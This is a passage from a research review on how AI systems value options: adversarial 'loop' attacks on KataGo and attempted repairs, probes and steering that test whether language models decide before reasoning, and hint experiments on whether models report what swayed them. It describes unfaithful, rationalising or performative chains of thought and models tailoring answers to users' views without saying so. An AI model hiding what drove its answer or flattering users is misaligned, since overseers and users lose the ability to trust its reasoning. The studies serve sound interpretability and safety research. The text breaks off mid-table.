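Wang and colleagues also compared pairs of nearly identical positions in which only one contained a complete loop. In one pair from a real game, changing the colour of a single stone broke the loop but shifted the score by at most one point and left the best next moves the same. Many versions of KataGo nevertheless evaluated the two positions very differently, so they had learned to give the loop more salience than its effect on the game justifies. A few channels in layer 26 of the network differed strongly between the two positions, and later training against the attack changed the same channels. The researchers didn't intervene on those channels, and other differences appeared in earlier layers, so the cause may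 lie there.

In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the follow-up research, KataGo's developer attributes the fault to a lack of data, because loops are rare in self-play and what the network learns about ordinary groups doesn't carry over well to the many kinds of loop. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited the weakness. Any user can look up KataGo's priors and values, but finding the fault that way required knowing which positions to check.

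### Attempts to repair it

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08 percent of its training games from positions with loops. Within months, the original adversary lost all 50 games to one retrained network playing with search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the retrained networks, and it began winning again with a slightly different loop.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this repair, along with two other repairs, in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). In the first of the other two, they alternated nine times between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training a new adversary against KataGo. In the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer trained from scratch on its own games. The table gives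 win rates for adversaries trained to beat each version.

| Version under attack | At 4,096 visits | With more search |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no repair | 97% | 82% at 1 million, 72% at 10 million |
| May 2023, some training on loops | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| December 2023, more training on loops | 65% | 27% at 65,536 |
| May 2024, with newer attacks added | – | 56% at 65,536 |
| After nine rounds against adversaries | – | 42% at 65,536 |
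| Vision transformer | – | 78% at 65,536 |

The adversaries had different amounts of training, so the rows can't be used to rank the repairs, but they do show that every version still lost often to loops at search budgets where it plays well above human level. The December 2023 network also had a new weakness. It gave away two stones for no reason and then could not recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. An adversary exploiting this won 91 percent of games at 512 visits. KataGo's developer describes the weakness as a blind spot of both the policy and the value, only two or three moves deep, which is why search fixes it more easily than it fixes loops.

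After the nine rounds of retraining, the final version of KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries. A new adversary, trained with less than 5 percent of the defender's computing power, still won 81 percent of games at 512 visits. It won only 4 percent at 4,096 visits, so retraining and search together helped a lot in this case. Tseng and colleagues think that training against enough different attacks might eventually protect against new ones too. In their experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to defend against them.

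The vision transformer result rules out convolution as the sole cause, and Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. *ResTNet* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence that self-play is not the full explanation, because a convolutional network trained on a million human games, without any self-play, was also vulnerable. On 24 openings that already contained a loop, the existing adversary beat this network 70 percent of the time. It beat a network that mixed convolutional and transformer layers, trained on the same games, 24 percent of the time. Loops are presumably rare in human games too, so a lack of data would explain both results. The mixed network's better score came against an adversary that had not trained to beat it, and the other repairs also held up against adversaries that had not trained to beat them.

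### Valuation inside deliberation

AlphaZero's search applies the value estimate to each new position it reaches, so learned values guide the search throughout, not only at the start. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, has proposed that human thinking has a similar structure. In his theory, a *thought generator*, roughly the cortex, produces one thought at a time, such as a memory or a plan. Hundreds or thousands of learned *thought assessors* each predict something the thought will lead to, such as a sweet taste or the release of a stress hormone, and one of them estimates the thought's overall valence. Innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem combine these predictions with signals such as pain and hunger, and can override that estimate. A thought persists and may lead to action if its valence is positive, but is replaced by another thought if its valence is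 negative.

Byrnes illustrates this with a cake. The first bite tastes better than the assessors predicted, and this error updates them so that thoughts of eating the cake score higher from then on. With experience, a workable plan to get the cake scores higher than an idle thought about it, because such plans are more often followed by eating it. A person therefore tends to move from musing about the cake to planning to buying it. Valuation can also interfere with planning, as when a person who feels sick finds it unpleasant to order a cake for next week, despite knowing that the nausea will have passed by then.

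One objection is that vividly imagining the cake brings it to mind more strongly than looking up a cash machine on a map, though looking up the cash machine is more likely to lead to eating it. Byrnes replies that some signal in the brain must distinguish fantasies from viable plans, and that the assessors learn to use it, but he doesn't specify the signal. He presents the theory as his own view, not as a consensus in neuroscience. Recordings from rats suggest that they imagine each route in turn at a fork in a maze. This fits the idea that animals compare thoughts one after another, but it doesn't show that these assessors exist.

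If the theory is right, a bad valuation can end a line of thought before it produces the evidence that would correct the valuation. AlphaZero has some protection against this because √N keeps growing and eventually sends the search back to a neglected move, but nothing guarantees that a discarded thought will be reconsidered.

### How language models compare

Language models have something like a policy, since they assign a probability to every possible next token. At least one model, Qwen3-8B, also has something like an assessor, since Jiang and colleagues found a value axis in it that affects how readily it abandons an approach. A chain of thought can also work like a search, in which the model tries an option, rejects it and tries another.

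But no separate rule selects what the chain of thought examines next. The network that produced the prior also generates the alternatives, evaluates them and determines when to stop. Nothing counts how often it has considered each option, so nothing forces it to try a neglected one. If a model begins with a certain option 1 percent of the time, there is a 37 percent chance that none of 100 independent attempts will begin with it, and a single long chain of thought may never move beyond its first approach. In KataGo, by contrast, the search rule, the board and the final result are outside the network. A language model gets a comparable check only from something outside itself, such as the result of running code it has written.

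*TsuGO* (2026) gave language models Go problems in which they had to save or kill a group, and sorted a sample of their wrong answers by cause. Most were search failures, in which the model never entered the correct branch, accepted a weak line as decisive, or lost track of the stones partway through. In a game program, missing the correct branch would correspond to a prior that is too low, and accepting a weak line would correspond to a faulty value estimate. Losing track of the stones has no counterpart, because the program updates the board exactly.

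A game program's mistakes are also easier to diagnose. Its developers can look up the prior, visit count and average value of the move it should have played, and see whether the search neglected that move or examined it and misjudged it. A chain of thought provides no such record for an option the model never mentions.

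## Do language models decide before they reason?

Unlike a tree search, a chain of thought has no visit counts, so its text doesn't show whether the model was still undecided when it began writing. Researchers can instead record the model's activations at the end of the prompt, let it reason and act, and test whether a probe on those activations predicts the action. If it does, the model may have settled on the action first and written the reasoning to justify it. But the probe could also succeed because the prompt makes one action likely, even if the model hasn't yet decided.

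### Decisions about using a tool

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied a model's choice between calling a tool (an external function such as a weather lookup) and replying in words. Each prompt contained a user's request and a list of available functions. They tested two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two benchmarks. In When2Call, some requests fit a listed function, while others fit none or leave out information the function needs. The second benchmark, built from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), combines simple requests that a function can handle with requests that none can.

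The researchers trained logistic regression probes on the activations just before the first reasoning token to predict whether the model would call a tool. They report AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a prompt that leads to a tool call higher than one that doesn't (0.5 is chance). The best probes exceeded 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and 0.95 in three. Predictions got worse about 5 percent of the way into the reasoning and were almost perfect by the end. The early prediction agreed with the one at the end more than 80 percent of the time.

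For the steering experiment, Esakkiraja and colleagues took the difference between the mean early activations for prompts that led to a tool call and those for prompts that did not. They added or subtracted this vector at several strengths, using 100 new examples per condition. The table shows how often the strongest steering changed the model's action.

| Model | When2Call, away from a call | When2Call, towards a call | BFCL, away from a call | BFCL, towards a call |
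|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 49% | 62% | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 11% | 21% | 58% | 79% |

A vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no actions at all, so the effect depends on the direction.

In one example, the user writes "play baby Shark" and the only available function sets the volume. Without steering, Qwen reasons that it can't play audio, tells the user so, and makes no call. The probe had estimated the probability of a call at 0.16. When steered towards a call, Qwen again notes that the function only changes the volume, but concludes that setting the volume must be the right action and sets it to 100. Steering in the other direction can prevent a sensible call. When asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, Qwen normally runs the search. When steered away from a call, it writes almost three times as much reasoning, much of it about whether the city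 name needs a state, and then asks the user for more information.

Two other language models classified how the reasoning had changed. For Qwen on When2Call, both judges chose the same category in 58 of the cases where steering produced a tool call. In 53 of these, Qwen invented facts, default values or user wishes in its reasoning, and in the other 5 it acknowledged a problem and dismissed it. Esakkiraja and colleagues interpret this as rationalisation. But the set-up makes it hard to get any other result. Qwen had originally declined to make a call in all of these cases, often because no function fitted or something was missing, so reasoning that ends in a call has to invent or ignore something. When steering prevented a call, hesitation was more common. It was the main change in 18 of the 27 cases on which the judges agreed, and only 7 had a fluent argument for the new action.

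### Easy and hard questions

The kind of question affects whether an answer can be predicted in advance. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) gave five instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters four kinds of yes-or-no question. The models judged whether a sentence contains an anachronism (such as an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima), whether an action is socially acceptable, whether a statement about sport is plausible, and whether a conclusion follows from clues about the order of objects. Results in the table are averages over the five models.

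| Task | AUROC before reasoning | Change in accuracy from reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Social acceptability | 0.996 | −0.2 points |
| Anachronisms | 0.996 | +1.2 points |
| Sports | 0.910 | +9.4 points |
| Logical deduction | 0.748 | +9.7 points |

Cox and colleagues conclude that answers are easier to predict on tasks where reasoning helps less. The averages mostly fit this conclusion, but the relationship is loose. Reasoning helped almost as much on sports as on logical deduction, although the sports answers were much more predictable. On logical deduction, Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning (24 points) and also had the most predictable answers (0.878).

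The researchers also replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis on questions that a model had answered correctly. In 18 of the 20 model-task combinations, the answer changed at most 20 percent of the time. When the researchers instead inserted reasoning that pointed to the wrong answer, the models changed 52 to 78 percent of their answers on anachronisms, one of the two most predictable tasks. So the models often had an answer available at the start, but a contrary argument could still change it.

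In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared how two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, handled easy and hard questions. They used three methods to predict the final answer at each point in the reasoning. A probe predicted it from the pooled activations up to that point. Forced answering cut the reasoning off and made the model choose immediately. A monitor, another language model, read the reasoning so far and reported whether it had indicated an answer yet.

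On MMLU, a multiple-choice test mostly of recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning, while the monitor detected no answer until later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that take several steps, all three started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measure the mismatch by how differently the accuracies of the probe and the monitor rise during the reasoning. A value near 0 means they rise together. For DeepSeek-R1, the value was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast was smaller for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227.

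They call reasoning *performative* when the model is already confident of its answer but writes as if it were still working it out. On a question about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe on DeepSeek-R1 showed over 90 percent confidence from the first step. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and it went through all four options three times. But early confidence isn't always final. On a question about Python 3, the probe reached 90 percent confidence in an answer that is right only for Python 2. The model then noted the version in its reasoning, and the text and the probe switched to the correct answer at about the same time.

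Confident responses also contained fewer changes of direction. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses, the probe on DeepSeek-R1 started at 90 percent confidence or higher and never fell below 90 percent. These responses had 0.020 reconsiderations, realisations and backtracks per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. This suggests that phrases such as "Wait" often reflect real uncertainty. Similarly, Jiang and colleagues found that the value axis dropped just before Qwen backtracked. Boppana and colleagues claim that such turns occur almost exclusively in responses with large shifts in belief, but a roughly twofold difference does not support so strong a claim. They also found that neither the shift in the probe nor the change of direction in the text consistently came first.

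### Arguments that fit a verdict

If a model starts with a verdict, that verdict may shape its argument. In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) looked for a direction in a model's activations that represents many kinds of verdict. They had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct support or oppose statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option", and used principal component analysis to find the direction along which its activations varied most. In layer 28, this direction accounted for 26.3 percent of the variance, and positions along it had a correlation of 0.89 with the model's verdicts.

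The same direction also tracked judgments unrelated to politics. When the model judged words as positive or negative, positions along it correlated at 0.964 with positions along a direction fitted to those judgments. For true and false statements about the alphabet, the correlation was 0.995. Lu and colleagues call it the Valence-Assent Axis because it seems to represent both what is good and what is true. The preference vector that Gilg and colleagues fitted to choices between tasks also separated true statements from false ones.

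The correlations may overstate how similar the directions are. If true and false statements form two well-separated clusters, any two directions that separate the clusters will give highly correlated scores, even if the directions are quite different. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the directions aren't identical. The steering results are better evidence that the judgments share something. Steering along the direction taken from value judgments changed how the model classified news headlines and which word it chose from pairs such as "correct" and "incorrect". It had no significant effect on choices between neutral words such as "apple" and "banana".

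Steering also changed the arguments the model wrote before its answer. To support the false claim that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet, it wrote that "i" comes before "h". On a question about toads and frogs, it wrote about their differences when steered towards "no" and their taxonomic relationship when steered towards "yes". In all eight models that Lu and colleagues tested, which had 3 to 72 billion parameters, stronger steering against the truth produced more arguments that used false premises to support the wrong answer.

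Arguments on disputed topics, such as whether aliens have visited Earth, often still seemed sound after steering. At the strongest setting, a judge model rated 66.7 percent of the arguments as sound when the researchers steered towards opposition, and 36.7 percent when they steered towards support. Someone who read only one of these arguments might therefore be unable to tell that steering had influenced the verdict.

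When Cox and colleagues steered their models towards wrong answers, the steering often seems to have damaged the reasoning instead of redirecting it into a neat justification. They sorted the reasoning by its faults. Sometimes the model invented a premise, for example that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, and drew the conclusion that followed from it. Sometimes it stated true premises and then drew a conclusion that contradicted them. Their judge model classified 200 of the examples twice, as a consistency check. The first time, it found only a faulty premise in 47, only a faulty conclusion in 40 and both in 108. The two faults occurred together more often as the steering got stronger.

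These experiments show that models can justify a decision that someone else imposes, but not how often they do this with their own decisions. When nobody is steering the model, researchers have to infer the real cause of a decision from what the explanation leaves out.

### The next word or the final answer

Probes can also mislead when researchers use them during the reasoning. Suppose a model is working out which of three suspects committed a crime. It will eventually name Clara, but the next name it will write is Ben. The activations at that point must contain whatever the model needs to write "Ben". If a probe often succeeds just before the model writes the correct name, it may be detecting the next word rather than a decision.

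Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separated these possibilities by training two probes at the same positions, one to predict the next candidate the text would name and the other to predict the final answer. Their main task used artificial puzzles in which a chain of rules leads to one of several candidates. They looked at the token just before the text first named a wrong candidate, if it hadn't yet named the right one. In Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe identified the next candidate 96.6 percent of the time, compared with 23.4 percent for guessing among the wrong candidates. The second identified the final answer 22.1 percent of the time, close to the chance level of 18.6 percent. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two probes were correct 86.7 and 24.0 percent of the time.

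The probe could read the final answer only when the model was about to write it. Its accuracy was 18.2 percent sixteen tokens before the answer's first mention in the conclusion, 39.3 percent four tokens before, and 85.7 percent one token before. Two tokens after the mention, accuracy fell to 38.9 percent.

A probe that was too weak would give a similar result, so Han and colleagues tested it by adding a vector for the correct answer to the activations. With the vector at a tenth of full strength, the probe's accuracy rose to 31.7 percent, from 22.1 percent without it. Any signal of this form already in the activations must therefore have been weak, but the model could still have encoded its answer in some other form.

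Han and colleagues also replaced the activations just before one candidate's name with activations from just before another's. The model wrote the second name next in 70 percent of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5 percent, compared with 0.3 percent without any replacement. The effect on the next name isn't surprising, since those activations had to contain the name. The lack of an effect on the answer suggests that in these puzzles, being about to name a candidate is quite separate from choosing it. They treat this experiment as exploratory.

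The result reversed in a second setting. Han and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions with its reasoning mode on, and looked at positions where the next option the model would mention wasn't its final answer. The probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 62.8 percentage points, while the probe for the next option beat its own by 23.0. The final-answer probe already beat its baseline by 40.2 points before the text had referred to any option. This probe also tracked the model's answer, not just the correct one. On the 102 questions that Qwen answered wrongly, it predicted Qwen's answer 79.8 percent of the time and the correct answer 11.5 percent.

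The two settings differ in model, task, positions and type of probe, so the comparison can't show which difference reversed the result. Han and colleagues tried to run both models on both tasks, but the probes for the next candidate didn't train reliably on the puzzles. The type of task is a plausible explanation, because the puzzles require working through a chain of rules, while many MMLU questions need only recall. Boppana and colleagues found the same contrast between recall and multi-step questions without changing the model.

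### What the prompt gives away

A probe placed before the reasoning begins is unlikely to be just detecting the next word, because the model is about to write something like "The user said" rather than its decision. The main concern is that the probe may be responding to features of the request that make a particular decision likely. A text-only baseline tests for this by training another classifier on the prompt's text, without the model's activations. If this classifier predicts the decision as well as the probe does, the probe's success isn't evidence that the model has already decided, although it might have.

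*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) includes this baseline. In its task, an assistant follows a group conversation and decides at each point whether to speak or stay silent. The paper compares Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode with a version of the same model fine-tuned to output the decision immediately. The table gives the AUROC of each prediction.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | From the text alone | From activations at the prompt | From activations after reasoning |
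|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mode | 0.631 | 0.664 | 0.976 |
| Direct classifier | 0.621 | 0.997 | – |

In reasoning mode, the activations at the prompt predicted the decision hardly better than the text did, and the difference was within the margin of error. The decision seems to have formed while the model was reasoning. In the direct classifier, the activations at the prompt predicted the decision almost perfectly, far better than the text did.

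Both high scores should be interpreted with care. After the reasoning ends, the activations also reflect the argument the model has just written, so the probe may be detecting that argument. The direct classifier outputs its decision as the next token, so Han and colleagues' findings about imminent words would predict its score of 0.997. It had certainly made its decision by then, but only because no reasoning was going to follow.

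The other studies do less to rule out that the prompt alone could predict the decision. In their main results, Esakkiraja and colleagues compare probes across layers and positions but not with a text-only baseline, and whether a function fits a request is often obvious from the text. Anyone who sees "play baby Shark" next to a function for setting the volume could guess that a model probably won't call it. Their second benchmark may be especially easy to predict from text, because half of it comes from a collection in which the functions never fit. Cox and colleagues don't report a text-only baseline for their probes either. A simple classifier might struggle to spot anachronisms, but a good text encoder, like the baseline Gilg and colleagues used for their preference vector, might do quite well.

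The monitor in Boppana and colleagues' experiments reads text, but it isn't a baseline of this kind, because it was told to report an answer only if the reasoning had indicated one. Someone who knew the subject could often predict DeepSeek-R1's answer to an easy question without reading any reasoning. The forced answers are stronger evidence, since they show that the model itself could already give the answer. But as the Python question showed, a model can be able to give an answer without having settled on it.

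Han and colleagues designed their puzzles so that surface features of the text don't reveal the answer. In their MMLU experiment, the baseline only guessed the most common answer letter. The results on wrongly answered questions make it unlikely that the probe was simply computing the correct answer from the question, but by then it could also draw on some of the model's reasoning. Lu and colleagues took their axis from the point where the model gives its verdict, so their study doesn't test whether a verdict can be predicted in advance.

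Repeated sampling can also help test whether a model decides before it reasons. Activations before the first reasoning token depend only on the prompt, so they are the same every time the prompt is run. If a model calls a tool in seven of ten runs, no probe at that point can distinguish the seven from the three, and the difference must have come from the random selection of tokens afterwards. If all ten runs agree, the prompt effectively determined the outcome, but the model may still have needed the reasoning to reach it. A person who multiplies two large numbers on paper gets the same product every time without knowing it in advance. Mendi and Bent found prompts where the reasoning varied but all the sampled responses chose the same wrong action, which was one reason reinforcement learning failed to improve their model.

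### What the steering changed

Steering changes the activations while the request stays the same, so it seems to answer the objection about the prompt. But to show that an early decision causes the later action, an experiment would have to change only the early state.

Esakkiraja and colleagues did not do this. They calculated their vector from activations before the reasoning, but added it both while the model processed the prompt and while it generated its response. The vector could therefore affect every reasoning token and the final choice between calling a tool and replying. The 79 percent flip rate shows that the direction influences tool use, but not that the state before reasoning had already determined the outcome. Adding an unrelated vector changed nothing, but that control only tests whether the choice of direction matters, so it can't show when the vector had its effect.

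One comparison suggests that steering had part of its effect during the reasoning. At the highest strength on When2Call, steering towards a tool call changed Qwen's action in 62 percent of cases with reasoning and 29 percent without. If steering only altered a decision Qwen had already made at the prompt, there would be no obvious reason for reasoning to double its effect. A long chain of thought gives the steering vector many more tokens to act on. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the two modes may differ in other ways.

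Cox and colleagues steered every token after the prompt, including those that state the answer, and they acknowledge that some of the effect may come from changing the answer directly. The cases where true premises led to the wrong conclusion fit this explanation, because the reasoning was correct and only the answer changed. Lu and colleagues' steering formula also covers all token positions. Their steering shifted the answer even when the model had to answer first and explain afterwards, so it can affect the answer without any reasoning before it.

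A cleaner experiment would steer the model only while it reads the prompt, stopping before the first reasoning token. Berg and Kaiser did something similar in their study of hidden valence. They steered models only while the models reread a passage, and found that the stored activations could still shift a later choice. Their models answered without a long chain of thought, so it is unclear whether such an effect would last through several hundred tokens of reasoning.

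The reverse experiment changes the reasoning and leaves the prompt alone. When Mendi and Bent cut Qwen's reasoning short, many of its decisions about whether to speak changed. Replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more decisions, so these changes alone do not show that the content of the reasoning matters. Disrupting the reasoning pushes Qwen towards its behaviour without reasoning, where it wrongly speaks at 98.9 percent of the points that call for silence. Mendi and Bent therefore compared the filler with the first half of the real reasoning. The real text had a modest but statistically reliable effect, bringing decisions back towards those Qwen made with its full reasoning. So the content of the reasoning had some influence, though less than the simpler test suggested.

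### Differences between tasks and models

The evidence for early decisions is strongest on tasks that a model can do without writing anything down, such as recalling a fact or recognising an anachronism. On puzzles and multi-step science questions, the answer is much less predictable at the start. Which tasks need written reasoning depends on the model. When Boppana and colleagues ran MMLU on smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, the answer was less predictable at the start, and for the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy began near chance. A large model may know the answer to a question that a small one has to work out.

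Even on hard questions, some of the reasoning comes after the answer is fairly clear. Boppana and colleagues tested stopping DeepSeek-R1's reasoning as soon as the probe reached a set confidence, then using the probe's answer. On MMLU, a 95 percent threshold saved 68 percent of the tokens and kept 97 percent of the original performance. On GPQA-Diamond, an 80 percent threshold saved half of the tokens and also kept 97 percent of the original performance.

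Training matters as well. Reinforcement learning rewards reasoning models mainly for reaching the right answer, which should make them rely more on their reasoning. Cox and colleagues found some support for this in GPT-OSS 20B. Its answers were less predictable before reasoning than those of the other models they tested on every task except anachronisms, and steering changed them hardly more than a random vector did. On anachronisms, the probe still scored above 0.9 but steering again had little effect, so in such a model a probe may be able to read an early answer that has little influence on the final one. However, this is only one model, and the steering method may not suit it. DeepSeek-R1's performative reasoning on MMLU also shows that a model trained this way can still have its answer ready early.

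In models that control vehicles and robots, the trained order of reasoning and action can matter a lot. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models to write their reasoning first and then act on it. When they replaced the reasoning with an incorrect version and kept the camera images the same, the navigation score fell from 72.14 to 11.84 percent, so the text before an action can clearly determine it in these models. They also trained models to choose an action first and explain it afterwards, and these performed better in both driving and robotics.

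In Mendi and Bent's study, fine-tuning on the decision token alone moved the point at which Qwen3-8B decided from the reasoning to the prompt. The fine-tuned model had an F1 score of 0.620 when it answered immediately, compared with 0.536 for the original model with reasoning. When the fine-tuned model reasoned first, its score dropped to 0.367.

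## Can a model report what swayed it?

The easiest way to inspect a model is to ask it what influenced its decision. This requires no access to its parameters or activations, and the model answers in plain language. But the same network produces both the decision and the answer, and some of the results above suggest that the answer may be unreliable. Models rated topics in a different order of importance from the one their own summaries implied, and when researchers used steering to impose verdicts on models, the models wrote arguments for those verdicts.

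### Hint experiments

To check a report, researchers need to know the true cause, so they supply one. They ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the model's reasoning acknowledges it:

acknowledgement rate = switches with an acknowledgement / all switches to the hinted answer

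If 30 of 100 answers switch and the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 12 of those 30 cases, the rate is 40 percent. The other 70 answers don't count, because the hint had no visible effect on them.

Turpin and colleagues used planted cues of this kind in 2023. In some prompts, the answers to the worked examples followed a positional pattern, and in others an authority figure seemed to favour one answer. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), these cues systematically changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought never mentioned them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Where reinforcement learning had increased a model's use of hints, the model acknowledged using them less than 2 percent of the time.

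Young repeated the experiment on 12 open reasoning models with 498 multiple-choice questions. Five of his hints added text to the prompt, and they changed 10,276 answers. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint 74.8 percent of the time, nearly twice the rate Chen and colleagues had found. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, his criterion for acknowledgment was broader, and the model may have changed in the meantime.

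The rates also depend on how responses are scored. Young used Claude Sonnet 4 as the main judge and asked it whether the reasoning relied on the hint to reach its answer. His second method accepted any response that matched a list of telltale phrases and sent the rest to three other models.

| The hint | Claude as judge | Phrases, then three judges |
|---|---|---|
| "You" chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
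| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains an answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap for the professor hint suggests that models often mention the professor without saying that his opinion decided their answer. A reader who checked only for mentions would conclude that the models were almost completely open about his influence.

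Some of the switches may also have nothing to do with the hint. In a sixth condition, Young added no text and only moved the target answer to first place, and about 3 percent of answers switched to it. If answers switch that often by chance, more than a quarter of the 650 switches after the "earlier conversation" hint would be coincidences, with no influence for the model to acknowledge. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using open-ended questions that the model had answered correctly without the hint, so it is unlikely to give the hinted wrong answer by chance.

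Models acknowledge subtler cues less often. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) used a test set called FACE-Eval to ask 15 open models contested questions, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Each question came with signs of the user's views, either an explicit summary or raw material such as emails, placed in the user's message or in a tool's output. When an answer took the user's side, the researchers checked whether the reasoning included an explicit decision to tailor the answer to the user's views. All 15 models did this more often for summaries than for raw material, and more often when the cue was in the user's message than when the same words came from a tool. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points (GLM 5.2) to 77 (OLMo 3.1-32B).

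The model might have taken the user's side in some of these answers even without a cue, although Gema and colleagues excluded cases where it took a firm position without one. They also used another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to detect tailoring in the transcripts. It reached an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.73, and giving it the chain of thought as well as the answer improved this by less than 0.02.

A model that acknowledges every hint could still be unable to report that it marks candidates down for career gaps. It can read and quote a hint because the hint is text in the prompt, but an evaluative prior is in the parameters, and nothing in the prompt states it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) likewise treats acknowledgement rates as a simple monitor that captures only part of what a faithful explanation requires.

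### What would count as introspection

A model would need something like introspection to report a prior that nobody has described to it. Here, a model *introspects* if its report draws on access to its own internal states that an outside observer with the same behavioural data lacks.

A correct self-description doesn't show that a model can detect what swayed it, because the model can produce one in other ways. It may base the description on what most people prefer, which will be correct if its own choices are typical. It may also base it on its earlier output, which anyone else could read. Or training may have produced a behaviour and a matching description separately, in which case the description would stay the same if the behaviour changed.

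Comșa and Shanahan (2025) use a weaker definition in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* They call a report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state that helped cause the report. When they asked Google's Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process, it claimed to have read the poem aloud several times. It cannot do this, so they attribute the description to imitation of human writers. They accept as introspective a case in which Gemini correctly judged that its sampling temperature, which controls how randomly it picks tokens, was low. The temperature had affected Gemini's text, and Gemini inferred the setting from that text. By the stricter definition this isn't introspection, since anyone who read the text could have inferred the same thing. In another example, with the temperature set high, Gemini said it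 did not directly have such a setting.

### Do models know themselves better than others do?

To test for privileged access, Binder and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model to predict properties of its own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character it would write. They then fine-tuned other models on the same facts about the first model. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the others did.

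This seems to meet the strict definition, since the other models had the same behavioural data. But Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) object in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that the models also differed from one another. A model that guesses what a typical model would answer will do best at predicting models similar to it, and it is most similar to itself. Success also wouldn't show that a model knows why it gives an answer. As Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Self-Interpretability*, a model could silently compute its answer and then read off the second character, which requires knowing only what it is about to write.

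Song and colleagues controlled for resemblance. They took pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and measured which sentence a model found more probable:

direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

They then asked the model questions such as which sentence was better English and measured how strongly it favoured each answer. If model A can introspect, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match model B's, even when B is nearly identical to A, differing, for example, only in the random numbers that training started from.

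Song and colleagues tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters and found that the correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even when both came from the same model. A model's answers matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but after accounting for similarity, they matched its own probabilities no better than those of other models. They got the same result when they asked models which next word was likelier, including in nonsense sentences and random strings of words, where no correct answer could make the models agree.

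This is a strict test, because a model with real access to its own probabilities would predict a near-identical model's probabilities almost as well as its own. Unlike Binder and colleagues, Song and colleagues did not train the models to predict themselves, and they acknowledge that larger closed models might do better. The experiments concern knowledge of language, so they don't directly test whether models can report preferences.

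Lindsey (2025) tried a more direct approach in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, describe work of this kind as injecting activations into the residual stream and asking the model to detect the disturbance, and they count it among the positive evidence for introspection. An observer who reads only the prompt can't know what the researchers injected, so this is a promising test of privileged access. But adding a concept's direction can also make a model more likely to mention that concept, so naming it isn't enough to show that the model detected the injection. Noticing an artificial disturbance may also be easier than recognising which ordinary leaning decided a case.

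### Reporting decision weights

Plunkett and colleagues tested whether models can report something much closer to a prior. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo. Each option had five attributes, and the character preferred the option with the higher score:

score = ω₁x₁ + ω₂x₂ + … + ω₅x₅

Here x is the normalised amount of an attribute, such as ceiling height, and ω is its *decision weight*. ω corresponds to weight times value in the toy hiring model, so a correct report of ω would not separate salience from valuation. The researchers drew each ω at random between −100 and 100, so the model could not use common sense to guess whether Macbeth liked high ceilings. The training data contained 50 choices per character and never stated the weights.

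The researchers estimated the weights the models had actually learned by fitting a logistic regression to 50 new choices per character. In separate conversations, they asked the models to report these weights. The table gives the correlations between the reported and estimated weights.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Trained preferences, reported by the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
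| Trained preferences, after training on choices only | 0.54 | 0.50 |
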